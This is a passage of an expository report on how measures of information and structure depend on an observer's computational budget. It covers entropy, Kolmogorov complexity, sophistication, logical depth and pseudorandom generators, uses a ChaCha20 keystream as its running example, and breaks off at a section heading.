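# Information and structure relative to a computationally bounded learner

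## Why would the amount of information in data depend on who is looking?

Information theory measures how much information data contain, usually by counting the bits needed to describe them. Its two classical measures, Shannon entropy and Kolmogorov complexity, put no limit on the computation used to find or read the description. An observer is anything that predicts, compresses or learns from the data, such as a person, a compression program or a neural network, and real observers have limited computation. Cryptographers, complexity theorists and machine-learning researchers have therefore built measures that depend on the observer's computational budget, meaning the running time, and sometimes the memory or the class of models, that it may use. Under these measures, the same pattern can be structure for one observer, a regularity that helps it predict or compress the data, and noise for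 another, part of what stays unpredictable after that observer has used all the structure it can.

For example, *ChaCha20 and Poly1305 for IETF Protocols* (Nir and Langley, 2018) specifies the encryption algorithm ChaCha20 for use on the internet. The algorithm turns a 256-bit key and a 96-bit nonce (a number used only once) into up to 256 gigabytes of "random-looking" bytes. When the key and nonce are both zero, the stream begins 76 b8 e0 ad a0 f1 3d 90 in hexadecimal. To a reader without the key, the whole file might as well be two trillion coin flips, but a reader who has the key can regenerate it on a laptop.

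The reader without the key has enough data to find it but not enough computing power. The stream is much longer than the key, and its first 64 bytes almost certainly fit only one key, so with unlimited time this reader could try all $2^{256}$ keys and find the right one. The question is whether a measure of information should give both readers the same number, or a few hundred bits for the reader with the key and two trillion for the reader without it.

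### Shannon entropy and mutual information

Claude Shannon's theory of 1948 starts from a source that produces outcomes with known probabilities. If a random variable $X$ takes the value $x$ with probability $p_x$, its entropy is

$$H(X) = \sum_x p_x \log_2 \frac{1}{p_x}.$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per flip. A coin that lands heads one time in five has 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.8 × 0.32, or about 0.72 bits. The best code for the outcomes of a source with entropy $H(X)$ uses between $H(X)$ and $H(X) + 1$ bits per outcome on average. Entropy describes the source, not the content of any particular message. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) point out in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* that a source with only two possible messages never has more than 1 bit of entropy, however long and intricate the messages are.

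If someone picks a ChaCha20 key at random and fixes the nonce, the entropy of the keystream is at most 256 bits, because the key determines the whole stream. Shannon's observer knows the distribution and has unlimited computation to work out the probability of any outcome. An encoder would need that computation to compress a keystream to 256 bits, because it must identify which of the $2^{256}$ possible streams it has, and that amounts to recovering the key. Decoding is quick, since it only requires running the cipher.

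Mutual information measures how much one variable tells an observer about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X),$$

where $H(Y|X)$ is the average entropy that $Y$ still has once the observer knows $X$. Suppose $X$ is a fair coin flip that somebody sends down a noisy line, and the line reverses one bit in five. The received bit $Y$ has an entropy of 1 bit by itself and 0.72 bits given $X$, so the mutual information is 0.28 bits. The assumption about computation sits in the word "given": the formula takes the observer to have drawn every conclusion about $Y$ that $X$ permits, whatever the labour.

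The data processing inequality then states that no calculation on $Y$ can raise this number. For every function $T$,

$$I(X;T(Y)) \le I(X;Y).$$

If the receiver in the example swaps all 0s and 1s, the mutual information stays at 0.28 bits, but if the receiver overwrites every bit with 0, it drops to zero. Grünwald and Vitányi explain that the formula for mutual information contains only probabilities, so renaming the outcomes one-to-one doesn't change it, and merging outcomes can reduce it but never increase it.

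The inequality gives an odd result for encryption, which can be a one-to-one renaming. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) consider messages encrypted with RSA, whose encryption key is public. Anyone with infinite computation can recover the plain text from the encrypted text, so both carry the same mutual information about whatever the reader wants to predict, such as an opponent's plans. But any actual reader can predict far better from the plain text. Xu and colleagues conclude that decryption creates usable information. Shannon's measure doesn't change, because the inequality applies equally to a renaming that takes a second to undo and one that takes longer than the age of the universe.

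### Kolmogorov complexity

Kolmogorov complexity drops the source and its probabilities and looks at a single string. It is the length of the shortest program that outputs the string and halts:

$$K(x) = \min\{|p| : U(p) = x\},$$

where $U$ is a fixed universal computer and $|p|$ is the length of the program $p$ in bits. A change of programming language shifts $K$ by at most a constant that does not depend on $x$.

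Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* compares three sequences of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001 2,500 times, and a one-line loop can print it. The second records flips of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than 10,000 bits can print it, because fewer than one in a million sequences of that length can be shortened by more than 20 bits. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s and compresses to roughly 7,200 bits. The binary digits of π also look like coin flips, but a fixed program can compute them given only the number of digits to print. Specifying that number takes about 30 bits for the first million digits.

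Like π, the ChaCha20 keystream can be printed by a short program. The program contains the cipher, the key and the nonce, and is at most some thousands of bits long. The file therefore holds very little information, whether measured by entropy or by Kolmogorov complexity. The two measures give similar results because, as Grünwald and Vitányi prove, the average complexity of a source's outcomes is close to its entropy whenever the source itself has a short description.

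This measure ignores an observer's computational limits in two ways. First, as Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) stress in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, $K$ places no bound on how long the program may run, so a ten-line program counts as a ten-line description even if it would run for billions of years. Second, $K$ is uncomputable. No algorithm returns the shortest program for every string, so an observer that always knew the shortest program would be more powerful than any computer.

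### Polynomial time, and the cost of the search

A theory of limited observers needs a line between the computations an observer can feasibly do and the ones it can't. Aaronson explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that theorists usually draw it by how the number of steps grows with the size $n$ of the problem. They call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that some fixed polynomial in $n$ bounds its steps. Doubling $n$ multiplies $n^2$ by four but squares $2^n$. Schoolbook multiplication of two $n$-digit numbers takes about $n^2$ steps, while the fastest method Aaronson reports for factoring an $n$-digit number into primes takes on the order of $2^{n^{1/3}}$.

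The convention of treating polynomial time as efficient has held up mostly well in practice. The boundary doesn't move under nearly any change in how one encodes the problem or builds the machine, and an efficient algorithm that calls another efficient algorithm remains efficient. Aaronson grants that there are exceptions: an algorithm with $n^{10000}$ steps is polynomial but useless, and one with $1.00000001^n$ steps is exponential but would be much faster in practice. A bounded learner is therefore an observer with a finite computing budget that usually grows polynomially with the size of the data. This distinction may be too coarse for machine learning. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) prove their results for polynomial versus super-polynomial time but expect finer gaps, such as the one between quadratic time and higher powers, to matter as well.

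A time limit can apply to the model, so that the program must run quickly, or to the search, so that the observer must find the program quickly. Goldberg and colleagues define $K^t(x)$ as the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ within $t$ steps. For the keystream, $K^t$ is still tiny, because the cipher is fast and the program can contain the key. $K^t$ therefore does not capture how hard it is for an observer without the key to find that program.

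That reader gets stuck on the search. Goldberg and colleagues describe MINKT, the problem of deciding, given a string, a length $s$ and a time $t$, whether some program of at most $s$ bits prints the string within $t$ steps. It is easy to check a proposed program by running it. But if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert on typical outputs), no polynomial-time algorithm can solve MINKT for every string. Most cryptographers believe such functions exist, though nobody has proved it. A learner also has to find the program, not just decide whether one exists.

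Much of the theory nonetheless limits only the computation used to run the model. Finzi and colleagues require a model to assign a probability to any string of length $n$, and to produce samples, within $T(n)$ steps. They then take the best such model, however much computation it takes to find. Their definition still keeps the key out of the model because it scores the model on average over a random variable, so the observer must in effect choose a model before the key is drawn.

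### The two-part code

Entropy and Kolmogorov complexity each return a single total, with structure and noise lumped together. A two-part code separates them. It first describes a model $H$ and then describes the data $D$ with the help of that model, and the minimum description length principle, or MDL, selects the model with the smallest sum

$$L(H) + L(D|H), \qquad L(D|H) = -\log_2 P(D|H).$$

The second formula turns probabilities into code lengths: data to which the model gives a probability of 1/8 cost 3 bits.

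Suppose somebody flips a biased coin 1,000 times and gets 200 heads. The table compares four models, leaving out the small, fixed amount of information needed to specify the type of model.

| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the flips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fair coin | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One coin with heads probability 0.2 | 10 | 722 | 732 |
| A separate probability for every ten flips | 346 | about 640 | about 986 |
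| A copy of the whole sequence | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The 10 bits in the second row encode the number of heads, which lies between 0 and 1,000. The third row overfits: its hundred separate probabilities track chance variation in the flips, which shortens the description of the data by about 80 bits but adds 336 bits to the model. MDL selects the single biased coin, which gives 10 bits of structure and 722 bits of noise. Even 10 bits is more than the model needs. Five bits can specify one of 32 evenly spaced probabilities, and the one nearest 0.2 fits the flips almost as well as the exact proportion, for a total of about 727 bits.

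The same principle gives two answers for the keystream. An observer that can find the key uses the model "ChaCha20 with this key", which takes a few thousand bits to describe and leaves no noise. An observer that cannot find it does best by modeling the keystream as fair coin flips, so it records no structure and two trillion bits of noise.

As stated, MDL gives the same answer as the observer that finds the key, because it compares all the candidate models and doesn't count the computation this takes. If the candidates are all possible programs, no algorithm can make this comparison. Grünwald therefore restricts the descriptions to a class in which a computer can always find the shortest one, although some regular sequences then stay uncompressed. He makes this restriction for practical reasons, whereas the observer-dependent measures include a similar restriction in the definition of information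 itself.

### Knowledge, goals and computation

When people say that information depends on the observer, they often mean that it depends on what the observer already knows. The classical theories handle this well, through conditional entropy and through conditional complexity $K(x|y)$, the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ when given $y$ as input. But they understate how much the ChaCha20 key helps a reader who cannot compute it. The key is 256 bits long, and giving an observer 256 bits can lower the complexity of any string by only about 256 bits. For this reader, the key saves two trillion bits.

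Information can also depend on what the observer cares about. An archivist wants every pixel of a photograph, while someone else only wants to know whether it shows a dog. Shannon deliberately left meaning out of his theory, but rate-distortion theory, its branch for lossy compression, lets the user specify which errors matter and how much error is acceptable, and gives the minimum number of bits needed. This kind of dependence on the observer doesn't require a limit on computation either.

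The remaining difference between observers is in what they can compute. Two readers of an RSA message may both know the public key, hold the same encrypted text and want the same plain text, yet only the one with a vastly faster machine may be able to recover it. Neither conditioning nor a change of goal accounts for this difference, which is the subject of the rest of this report.

If a larger computational budget lets a mind find structure in what looks like noise to a mind with a smaller one, the two could study the same data and form different concepts without either making a mistake. This bears on the claim that different minds will arrive at the same concepts because those concepts are in the data for any good reasoner to find. One line of work makes that claim precise with "natural latents", which are hidden variables defined for reasoners with unlimited computation.

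## Can structure be told from noise without mentioning a computing budget?

To use a two-part code, someone must choose which models to allow. From the 1970s on, several researchers tried to avoid that choice. They let any program serve as a model, set no limit on its running time, and asked how much of the information in a single string is meaningful and how much is accidental. Sophistication, the Kolmogorov structure function and effective complexity all depend on the length of the best model. Logical depth instead measures the time a short program takes to produce the string.

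Four strings make good test cases: a million zeros, a million fair coin flips, the first million digits of π, and the final state of a cellular automaton. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update at once, each applying the same fixed rule to the states of its neighbours. Suppose this one is a ring of a million cells that starts with a single black cell and runs for a billion steps. A measure of structure should be low for the zeros and for the coin flips. Many people would expect it to be higher for the automaton, at least if the rule produces intricate patterns.

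### Sophistication

The simplest version of sophistication uses a finite set of strings as the model. If the set $S$ contains $x$, one can describe $x$ by a program that lists the members of $S$ and halts, followed by the position of $x$ in the list. The shortest such program has length $K(S)$, and the position takes $\log_2|S|$ bits. Sophistication is the length of the simplest model that keeps this description close to the shortest possible:

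$$\mathrm{soph}_c(x) = \min_S\{K(S) : x \in S,\; K(S) + \log_2|S| \le K(x) + c\}.$$

The allowance $c$, or significance level, is the number of bits by which the two-part description may exceed the shortest program. In the earlier example of 1,000 flips of a biased coin with 200 heads, specifying the set of all 1,000-flip sequences with exactly 200 heads takes 10 bits on top of a small fixed program, and specifying the sequence's position in that set takes about 717 bits. A typical sequence in the set has no description much shorter than this, so its sophistication is at most about 10 bits.

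Moshe Koppel coined the word "sophistication" in the 1980s for a version that uses functions instead of sets. Vitányi's *Meaningful Information* develops the idea for finite strings. The model is a program $p$ that halts on every input and prints $x$ when given some input $d$. The set and function versions agree up to terms that grow with the logarithm of the string's length.

The definition depends on requiring $p$ to always halt. Without this requirement, $p$ could be a general-purpose interpreter of fixed length and $d$ the shortest program for $x$, so every string would have a sophistication of about zero. *Algorithmic Statistics* reports this result for models that may not halt.

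### The structure function and effective complexity

Kolmogorov's own proposal, from 1974, was a curve. For each number of bits $\alpha$ that one is willing to spend on the model, it gives the size of the smallest set that contains $x$:

$$h_x(\alpha) = \min_S\{\log_2|S| : x \in S,\; K(S) \le \alpha\}.$$

The model and the position together describe $x$, so their total length, $\alpha + h_x(\alpha)$, is at least $K(x)$, up to a constant. Up to the same constant, the curve therefore stays on or above the line $K(x) - \alpha$. In *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, Vereshchagin and Vitányi call the model where the curve first meets this line the minimal sufficient statistic. Its length is the number of meaningful bits in $x$, and the remaining bits are noise. With fewer bits, even the best model underfits, and each bit beyond that length stores one bit of noise.

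For the coin flips, the curve starts at about a million and lies on the line from the beginning. For the zeros, it drops to zero almost at once. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that, up to logarithmic terms, for every shape these constraints permit, some string has a curve of that shape. For some strings, the curve stays well above the line until the model is nearly as long as the string.

Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd reached a similar idea from physics in *Information measures, effective complexity, and total information* (1996). Gell-Mann and Lloyd (2004), in *Effective Complexity*, describe the quantity as the length of a highly compressed description of an object's regularities. Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008), in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, made it precise with a probability distribution $E$ as the model. The distribution has to satisfy two conditions:

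$$K(E) + H(E) \le K(x) + \Delta, \qquad E(x) \ge 2^{-H(E)(1+\delta)}.$$

Under these conditions, the length of the model's description plus its entropy is only slightly more than the length of the shortest description of $x$, and $x$ is a typical outcome. The effective complexity of $x$ is the smallest $K(E)$ among the distributions $E$ that meet the conditions. A scientist may also restrict the distributions, for instance to those that predict a fine-structure constant near 1/137, which usually raises the effective complexity. The measure can thus depend on which regularities an observer considers important, but not on what the observer can compute.

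### Logical depth

Charles Bennett introduced logical depth in 1988. In its simpler form it is the running time of the fastest program that is nearly as short as possible:

$$\mathrm{depth}_c(x) = \min\{\mathrm{time}(p) : U(p) = x,\; |p| \le K(x) + c\}.$$

The allowance $c$ is needed because a program a few bits longer may run far faster. *what increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012) gives a stricter form, in which an object is $d$-deep with $s$ bits of significance if every program that computes it in fewer than $d$ steps could itself be compressed by at least $s$ bits. Any quicker origin for the object would then require $s$ bits of ad hoc assumptions. With both parameters, one can prove a slow-growth law, under which a fast process has only a small probability of turning a shallow object into a deep one. For example, a sterile broth doesn't become a colony of bacteria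 overnight, although life did arise over geological time.

### The four strings

The table leaves out small constants.

| String | Kolmogorov complexity | Sophistication and effective complexity | Logical depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million zeros | A short program | Very low | About a million steps |
| A million coin flips | About a million bits | Very low | About a million steps |
| A million digits of π | A short program | No more than the length of that program | Trillions of steps for a simple method, far fewer if $c$ admits a longer and faster program |
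| The automaton after a billion steps | A short program plus about 30 bits for the number of steps | No more than the length of that program | Up to $10^{15}$ cell updates, fewer if a shortcut exists |

Coin flips count as unstructured under all the measures, but not under Kolmogorov complexity alone. Sophistication, however, can't be used to distinguish the automaton from the zeros. The set that contains only $x$ is always an admissible model, so sophistication never exceeds Kolmogorov complexity by more than a constant, and anything with a short program has low sophistication.

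Adding randomness to the automaton doesn't help. The output of any short program that flips coins is almost certainly a typical member of the set of outputs with about the same probability, and describing that set takes only the program and a logarithmic number of extra bits (Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette, 2014, *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*).

Logical depth separates the automaton from the zeros, but running time is a doubtful measure of structure. Aaronson and colleagues point out that short, fast programs such as Conway's Game of Life can produce very complicated patterns. *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* (2016) argues that an object can also be highly organised because its description is long, and that such an object may have little depth.

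### Sophisticated strings and the busy beaver

Strings with high sophistication do exist. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* (Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a string that records, for every program shorter than $n$ bits, whether it halts. The string has $2^n - 1$ bits but a complexity of only about $n$, because it can be reconstructed from the number of programs that halt. A computer can run all the programs side by side until that many have stopped, which means waiting for the slowest of them, and then mark the rest as never halting.

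That wait is the link between sophistication and depth. The busy beaver function $BB(k)$ is the longest time that any $k$-bit program runs before it halts, and it grows faster than every computable function. Its inverse, $bb(t)$, is the length of the shortest program that runs for at least $t$ steps and then halts, so it converts running times back into bits. Antunes and colleagues prove that

$$bb(\mathrm{depth}_c(x)) \approx \mathrm{soph}_c(x),$$

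where both the values and the allowance $c$ may shift by a multiple of $\log|x|$. An earlier result by Antunes and Fortnow had already tied a smoothed form of sophistication to a busy beaver version of depth.

One half of the proof uses a model to bound a running time. Suppose a program $p$ halts on every input and prints $x$ on input $d$. A program only slightly longer than $p$ can run $p$ on every input of the same length as $d$, which takes at least as long as computing $x$, so the depth of $x$ is at most about $BB(|p|)$. The other half starts from a nearly shortest program for $x$ and a time limit within which it finishes. An interpreter that stops every program at that limit always halts, so it counts as a model, and its length is roughly the number of bits needed to specify the limit. These bits add almost nothing to the total description length, because a program that runs for so long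 must already contain the same information.

Ay and colleagues find that, under a mild technical condition, a string's depth becomes astronomical as soon as its effective complexity exceeds roughly the number of bits needed to state its Kolmogorov complexity (around 20 for a million-bit string, plus constants). The depth then exceeds, for example, a tower of exponents as tall as the string's Kolmogorov complexity. If a nearly shortest program ran faster than that, the string would be a typical member of a simple set, the set of everything that programs of that length can print within the time limit, so its effective complexity would be low.

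A string with substantial sophistication has no short description that any physical computer could run. Vitányi reports that Kolmogorov doubted such strings occur in nature. The theory is consistent, but it measures almost entirely structure that no real process would have had time to produce from a short description.

Both measures are also sensitive to the allowance $c$. Antunes and colleagues show that for infinitely many strings, raising $c$ by a multiple of $\log c$ lowers sophistication by at least three quarters of the string's length. For logical depth, *On the Logical Depth Function and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* (Antunes, Souto and colleagues, 2013) constructs a sequence of strings whose depths go from incomputable to computable when the allowance increases by one bit. One remedy for sophistication is to minimise $c + \mathrm{soph}_c(x)$, which penalises a larger $c$.

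### Why nobody can point to a sophisticated string

Chaitin's incompleteness theorem rules out any proof that a particular string is highly sophisticated. For every sound system of axioms there is a constant $L$ such that the system cannot prove $K(x) > L$ for any string $x$ written out in full. Otherwise a program could search through all proofs for the first one that establishes $K(x) > L$ for some $x$, and print that $x$. The program needs only the axioms and the number $L$, so for large $L$ it is shorter than $L$ bits, which contradicts the proof it found.

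Sophistication can't exceed complexity by more than a constant, so the same ceiling applies to sophistication. Finzi and colleagues note that $L$ is often no more than a few thousand bits, whereas the largest AI models store terabytes. The theorem also applies to the halting string, because although the string has an exact definition, for large $n$ no system of axioms can settle all its bits, so nobody can write it out and prove the result correct.

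### Encrypted files count as simple

For an observer with a limited budget, the more serious failing is with strings that are easy to make but hard to recognise. ChaCha20 encrypts a file by combining it bit by bit with a keystream, so an encrypted file of zeros is the keystream itself. The keystream has a short program, so its sophistication and effective complexity are low. Its depth is also low. *Witness Complexity of Short Descriptions* (Buono, 2026) finds that, for the output of a pseudorandom generator, a close relative of logical depth lies between the length of the output and the running time of the generator. For a fast cipher, these are nearly the same.

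For a reader without the key, a measure that ignores computing limits correctly assigns the keystream little structure but understates its noise. For an encrypted novel, the measure also overstates the structure. An unlimited observer can decrypt the file, so the measure assigns it about as much structure as the novel, even though a reader without the key can use none of it.

The opposite error occurs with systems such as mixing fluids. Finzi and colleagues observe that, with unlimited computation, one could simulate the whole process from simple laws and suitable random starting data, so the swirls would need no description of their own. An observer without enough computation to run the simulation has to learn what the swirls look like.

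### Partial repairs

Computational depth brings in a time limit $t$ directly. It is the difference between time-bounded and unbounded complexity,

$$K^t(x) - K(x),$$

or the number of bits by which the shortest description grows when the program has to finish within $t$ steps. For the zeros and the coin flips it is close to zero under any reasonable limit. For the automaton it depends on $t$. With $10^{16}$ steps or so, a program can simulate the whole run and the difference vanishes. With $10^{10}$ steps, and if the rule has no shortcut, a program may have to store most of the million bits. This is a clear gain over logical depth, since the result comes in bits and the budget is explicit. For the keystream, however, the difference is still about zero, because $K^t$ doesn't count the cost of finding the key. And $K(x)$ remains uncomputable.

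Aaronson and colleagues took a more practical route by simulating coffee and cream as they mix. They wanted a quantity that rises and then falls during mixing, since both the layered cup and the fully mixed cup are easy to describe. The simulated cup was a square grid that started with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half. In one version, each step swapped a neighbouring pair of unlike particles. In the other, cream particles moved randomly and independently, and could share a cell.

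To estimate structure, they averaged each cell with its neighbours, sorted the averages into three levels (mostly coffee, mixed, mostly cream) and compressed the blurred picture with the program gzip. They call the size of the compressed file apparent complexity. They estimated entropy by the compressed size of the unblurred grid.

Entropy rose in both versions, while apparent complexity rose and then fell. Its peak grew in proportion to the side of the grid, and the time to reach the peak grew with the square of the side. But part of this rise and fall came from sorting the cells into levels. Where cream shades evenly into coffee, some row lies on the border between two levels, and tiny fluctuations move its cells back and forth between them. The researchers therefore used seven levels and changed any cell within one level of its row's majority value to that value. Apparent complexity still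 rose and fell in the version with swaps, but it flattened out in the version with independent particles.

For independent particles, they could prove that the flat curve is right. The expected amount of cream in a square block depends only on the block's row and the time, and in large enough blocks the actual amount is almost always close to it. The grid size $n$ and the time $t$ then determine the whole blurred picture, up to corrections of one shade, so its complexity is at most about $\log_2 n + \log_2 t$ bits. That is around 20 bits for a grid of side 100 after 10,000 steps. But for a grid of that size, the proof with ten shades of grey would need blocks more than 54 cells wide, so it is relevant mainly to much larger grids.

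The evidence for the version with swaps is only numerical, and gzip can show that a picture is simple but never that it is complex. The remaining hump may be another artefact, because the swap rule is closely related to the symmetric exclusion process, a standard model in probability theory in which the number of particles in a region also stays close to its expected value.

The method is still instructive because blurring, in effect, severely limits the observer. The only model it allows is the set of all states that blur to the same picture. Apparent complexity can be large in cases where sophistication can't, and anyone can compute an estimate of it. But someone has to choose the blur. Aaronson and colleagues defend local averaging on physical grounds, since particles interact with their neighbours and large features are easier to see than small ones.

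*Relaxing the Kolmogorov Structure Function for Realistic Computational Constraints* (Lee, Finn and Ermon, 2022) applies a similar restriction to Kolmogorov's curve. The original curve is infeasible to compute because the number of possible descriptions grows exponentially with their length and each may run for any amount of time. The constrained version accounts for realistic computational limits, so it can be computed efficiently. For a dataset, it is the sum of one curve per data point, and each curve reflects how typical that point is of the rest. Lee and colleagues used these curves to find examples that were easy, mislabeled or part of a hidden subgroup. However, the result now depends on the chosen constraints as well as on the data.

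### Why a time limit makes sophistication trivial

Finzi and colleagues show that replacing $K(x)$ with $K^t(x)$ in the definition of sophistication, with no other change, makes sophistication trivial for every string. Let the model be an interpreter with a timer, which runs whatever program it receives and prints a 0 if the program hasn't finished within the limit. This interpreter has a fixed length and halts on every input, so it is an admissible model. Let the data part be the shortest program that prints $x$ in time, which has length $K^t(x)$. The two parts together exceed $K^t(x)$ only by the length of the interpreter. As long as $c$ covers that length, the sophistication of $x$ is at most a constant, whether $x$ is a novel, a keystream or a run of coin flips.

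Without a time limit, the halting requirement ruled out the general-purpose interpreter as a model, because some programs never stop. A timer ensures that the interpreter always halts, and a fixed limit $t$ takes very few bits to specify. All the structure then moves into the data part, which is itself a program and can contain anything. Finzi and colleagues' own measure, epiplexity, also requires a model to assign probabilities within the time limit. The interpreter has no evident way to do this, because it would have to search through all the programs that might print the string.

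## When does a fully determined string count as random?

Sophistication and logical depth characterise a string by the programs that could have produced it. Cryptographers instead count a string as random if an observer with limited computing resources can't tell it from coin flips. A ChaCha20 keystream can meet this standard even though a key and a short program determine every bit of it.

Probability theorists had tried something similar without the budget. As Finzi and colleagues recount, these theorists first wanted to call an infinite sequence random if it passed every statistical test. No sequence qualifies, because for any sequence $y$ there is a test that only $y$ fails, namely "does the sequence differ from $y$?" In 1966 Per Martin-Löf repaired the definition by allowing only tests that a computer can carry out. But under his definition no sequence that a program prints is random,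 including the digits of π and the output of every generator. In the early 1980s Manuel Blum, Silvio Micali and Andrew Yao allowed only tests that run in polynomial time, which some computed strings can pass.

This kind of randomness is a property of a procedure with a secret random input, not of any particular string. For example, a fast test can recognise the keystream of the all-zero key by its first bytes. The randomness depends on the observer not knowing which of the many possible keys was drawn.

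### One-way functions and negligible probabilities

The theory rests on one-way functions. A function $f$ is one-way if a polynomial-time algorithm computes it, but every polynomial-time algorithm $A$ that tries to invert it on a random $n$-bit input $X$ almost always fails:

$$\Pr[f(A(f(X))) = f(X)] \le \mathrm{negl}(n).$$

$A$ succeeds if it finds any input with the same output as the original $X$. The usual candidate for a one-way function is the multiplication of two large random primes, with factoring as the slow inverse. If P = NP, meaning that every problem with quickly checkable solutions is also quick to solve, then one-way functions do not exist. Most of what follows assumes that they do.

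$\mathrm{negl}(n)$ denotes a negligible function, which falls below $1/n^c$ for every constant $c$ once $n$ is large enough. For example, $2^{-n}$ is negligible, but $1/n^{100}$ is not. A polynomial-time observer can repeat an experiment $n^{100}$ times and would probably notice an event of probability $1/n^{100}$, but no polynomial number of repetitions makes an event of negligible probability likely.

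### Pseudorandom generators

Let $T$ be a test, an algorithm that reads a string and outputs 0 or 1. Its advantage in telling two random sources $X$ and $Y$ apart is

$$|\Pr[T(X)=1] - \Pr[T(Y)=1]|.$$

Two sources are computationally indistinguishable if every polynomial-time test has only a negligible advantage at telling them apart. A pseudorandom generator is a polynomial-time function $G$ that stretches a $k$-bit seed to $m > k$ bits and whose output on a random seed is computationally indistinguishable from $m$ coin flips.

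If a generator stretches 128 bits to 512, a test with unlimited time can try all $2^{128}$ seeds and output 1 when one of them produces the string it is given. It always outputs 1 on the generator's strings, and on coin flips it does so with probability at most $2^{-384}$, so its advantage is almost 1. A test that can try only $2^{40}$ seeds, about a trillion, has an advantage of about $2^{-88}$ with the same strategy. The generator is good if no other test that uses the same amount of computation does much better.

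Passing every efficient test is a strong requirement. Håstad, Impagliazzo and colleagues (1999), in *A Pseudorandom Generator from Any One-Way Function*, contrast it with the older practice of accepting any generator that passed a standard set of statistical tests. Linear congruential generators, long common in simulations, pass many of these tests but fail at least one polynomial-time test.

### Passing every test is the same as being unpredictable

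A learner usually tries to predict data rather than test it. Blum and Micali also started from prediction, with next-bit unpredictability, which means that no efficient algorithm that sees the first $i$ bits can guess the next one with probability noticeably above 1/2. This looks weaker than passing every test. Reyzin's *Pseudorandom Generators* gives the example of someone who encrypts letters that always begin with "Dear" and end with "Sincerely". An eavesdropper can work out the keystream bits at both ends, so the middle must be unpredictable from both sides, but next-bit unpredictability only covers prediction from the bits that come before.

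The two conditions are nevertheless equivalent. One direction is easy, because any predictor gives a test that outputs 1 when the predictor's guess is right. For the other direction, suppose a test $T$ outputs 1 more often on the generator's $m$-bit strings than on coin flips, by a margin of $\varepsilon$. The hybrid argument turns $T$ into a predictor.

1. Define $m+1$ mixed sources, the hybrids. Hybrid $i$ consists of the first $i$ bits of a generator output followed by $m-i$ coin flips. Hybrid 0 is therefore all coin flips and hybrid $m$ is all generator.
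2. Let $p_i$ be the probability that $T$ outputs 1 on hybrid $i$. The gap $p_m - p_0 = \varepsilon$ is the sum of $m$ differences between neighbouring hybrids, so for some $j$ the difference $p_{j+1} - p_j$ is at least $\varepsilon/m$.
3. To predict bit $j+1$ from the first $j$ bits, append a random guess $g$, fill the remaining places with coin flips and run $T$. If $T$ outputs 1, keep the guess. Otherwise switch to the opposite bit.
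4. Say that $T$ outputs 1 with probability $a$ when $g$ is correct and $b$ when it is wrong. The prediction is then right with probability $\frac12 a + \frac12(1-b)$. Hybrid $j+1$ has the correct bit in this place, so $p_{j+1} = a$, while hybrid $j$ has a coin flip there, so $p_j = \frac12(a+b)$. Substituting gives a success rate of $\frac12 + p_{j+1} - p_j$, which is at least $\frac12 + \varepsilon/m$.

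The predictor doesn't need to know $j$, because choosing it at random works just as well on average. The predictor's advantage is smaller than the test's by a factor of $m$. For 512-bit strings, a test with an advantage of 1 per cent yields a predictor that is right about 50.002 per cent of the time. This advantage is tiny, but dividing a non-negligible number by a polynomial never makes it negligible, so the generator still counts as broken in the theory.

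Reversing the output of a pseudorandom generator therefore leaves it unpredictable, because a test could quickly undo the reversal. Håstad and colleagues credit the equivalence to a 1982 paper by Yao, but according to Reyzin, the paper doesn't contain it. Reyzin says Yao was still wondering in that paper whether Blum and Micali's unpredictable generator would pass all tests, and that he found the proof later but didn't publish it.

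Tests and predictions match exactly only for full randomness. Vadhan's survey *Computational Entropy* considers the string $f(x)$ followed by $x$, for a one-way function $f$ and a random $n$-bit $x$. A test that sees the whole string can check that the first part is $f$ of the second, so the string appears to have only about $n$ bits of entropy. An observer that reads $f(x)$ first and then predicts $x$ bit by bit finds more than $n$ bits of entropy in total, because it can't compute $x$ from $f(x)$.

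### One-way functions are enough

Håstad and colleagues proved that pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. A generator gives a one-way function because an observer that could recover seeds from outputs could use this to distinguish the outputs from random strings. Proving the other direction, that any one-way function can be used to build a generator, took most of a decade.

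The construction is short when $f$ is a one-way permutation, meaning that it also matches the $n$-bit strings one-to-one with each other. Choose two random strings $x$ and $r$ and output

$$g(x,r) = (f(x),\; r,\; x \odot r),$$

where $x \odot r$ is 1 if $r$ picks out an odd number of 1s from $x$, and 0 otherwise. With $x = 1011$ and $r = 0110$, for instance, $r$ picks out the second and third bits of $x$, which are 0 and 1, so the result is 1. The first two parts of the output are perfectly random, because $f$ only shuffles the possible values of $x$. They also determine the last bit completely. But Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin proved in 1989 that an efficient algorithm that guesses this bit noticeably better than chance could be used to invert $f$. The output is thus one bit longer than the input and looks random throughout. To get more, set the extra bit aside, feed the rest back into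 $g$ and repeat. Going from 128 bits to 512 takes 384 rounds.

A general one-way function may produce some outputs far more often than others, and may discard part of its input. If $f$ ignores half of $x$, then $x$ is hard to guess from $f(x)$ even with unlimited computation. Håstad and colleagues dealt with these problems by running $f$ on many independent inputs and using hash functions to smooth the results.

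The original construction needed a seed of about $n^{10}$ bits for a one-way function on $n$ bits. Ignoring constants, a generator with a million-bit seed would be about as secure as a one-way function with a 4-bit input, which provides no security. Vadhan describes a newer construction with seeds of about $n^3$ bits, which raises the 4 bits to about 100. The theorem matters mainly because it shows that a single assumption, the existence of one-way functions, is enough. Practical ciphers such as ChaCha20 do not use these constructions, and their security is a separate conjecture.

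### Three computational entropies

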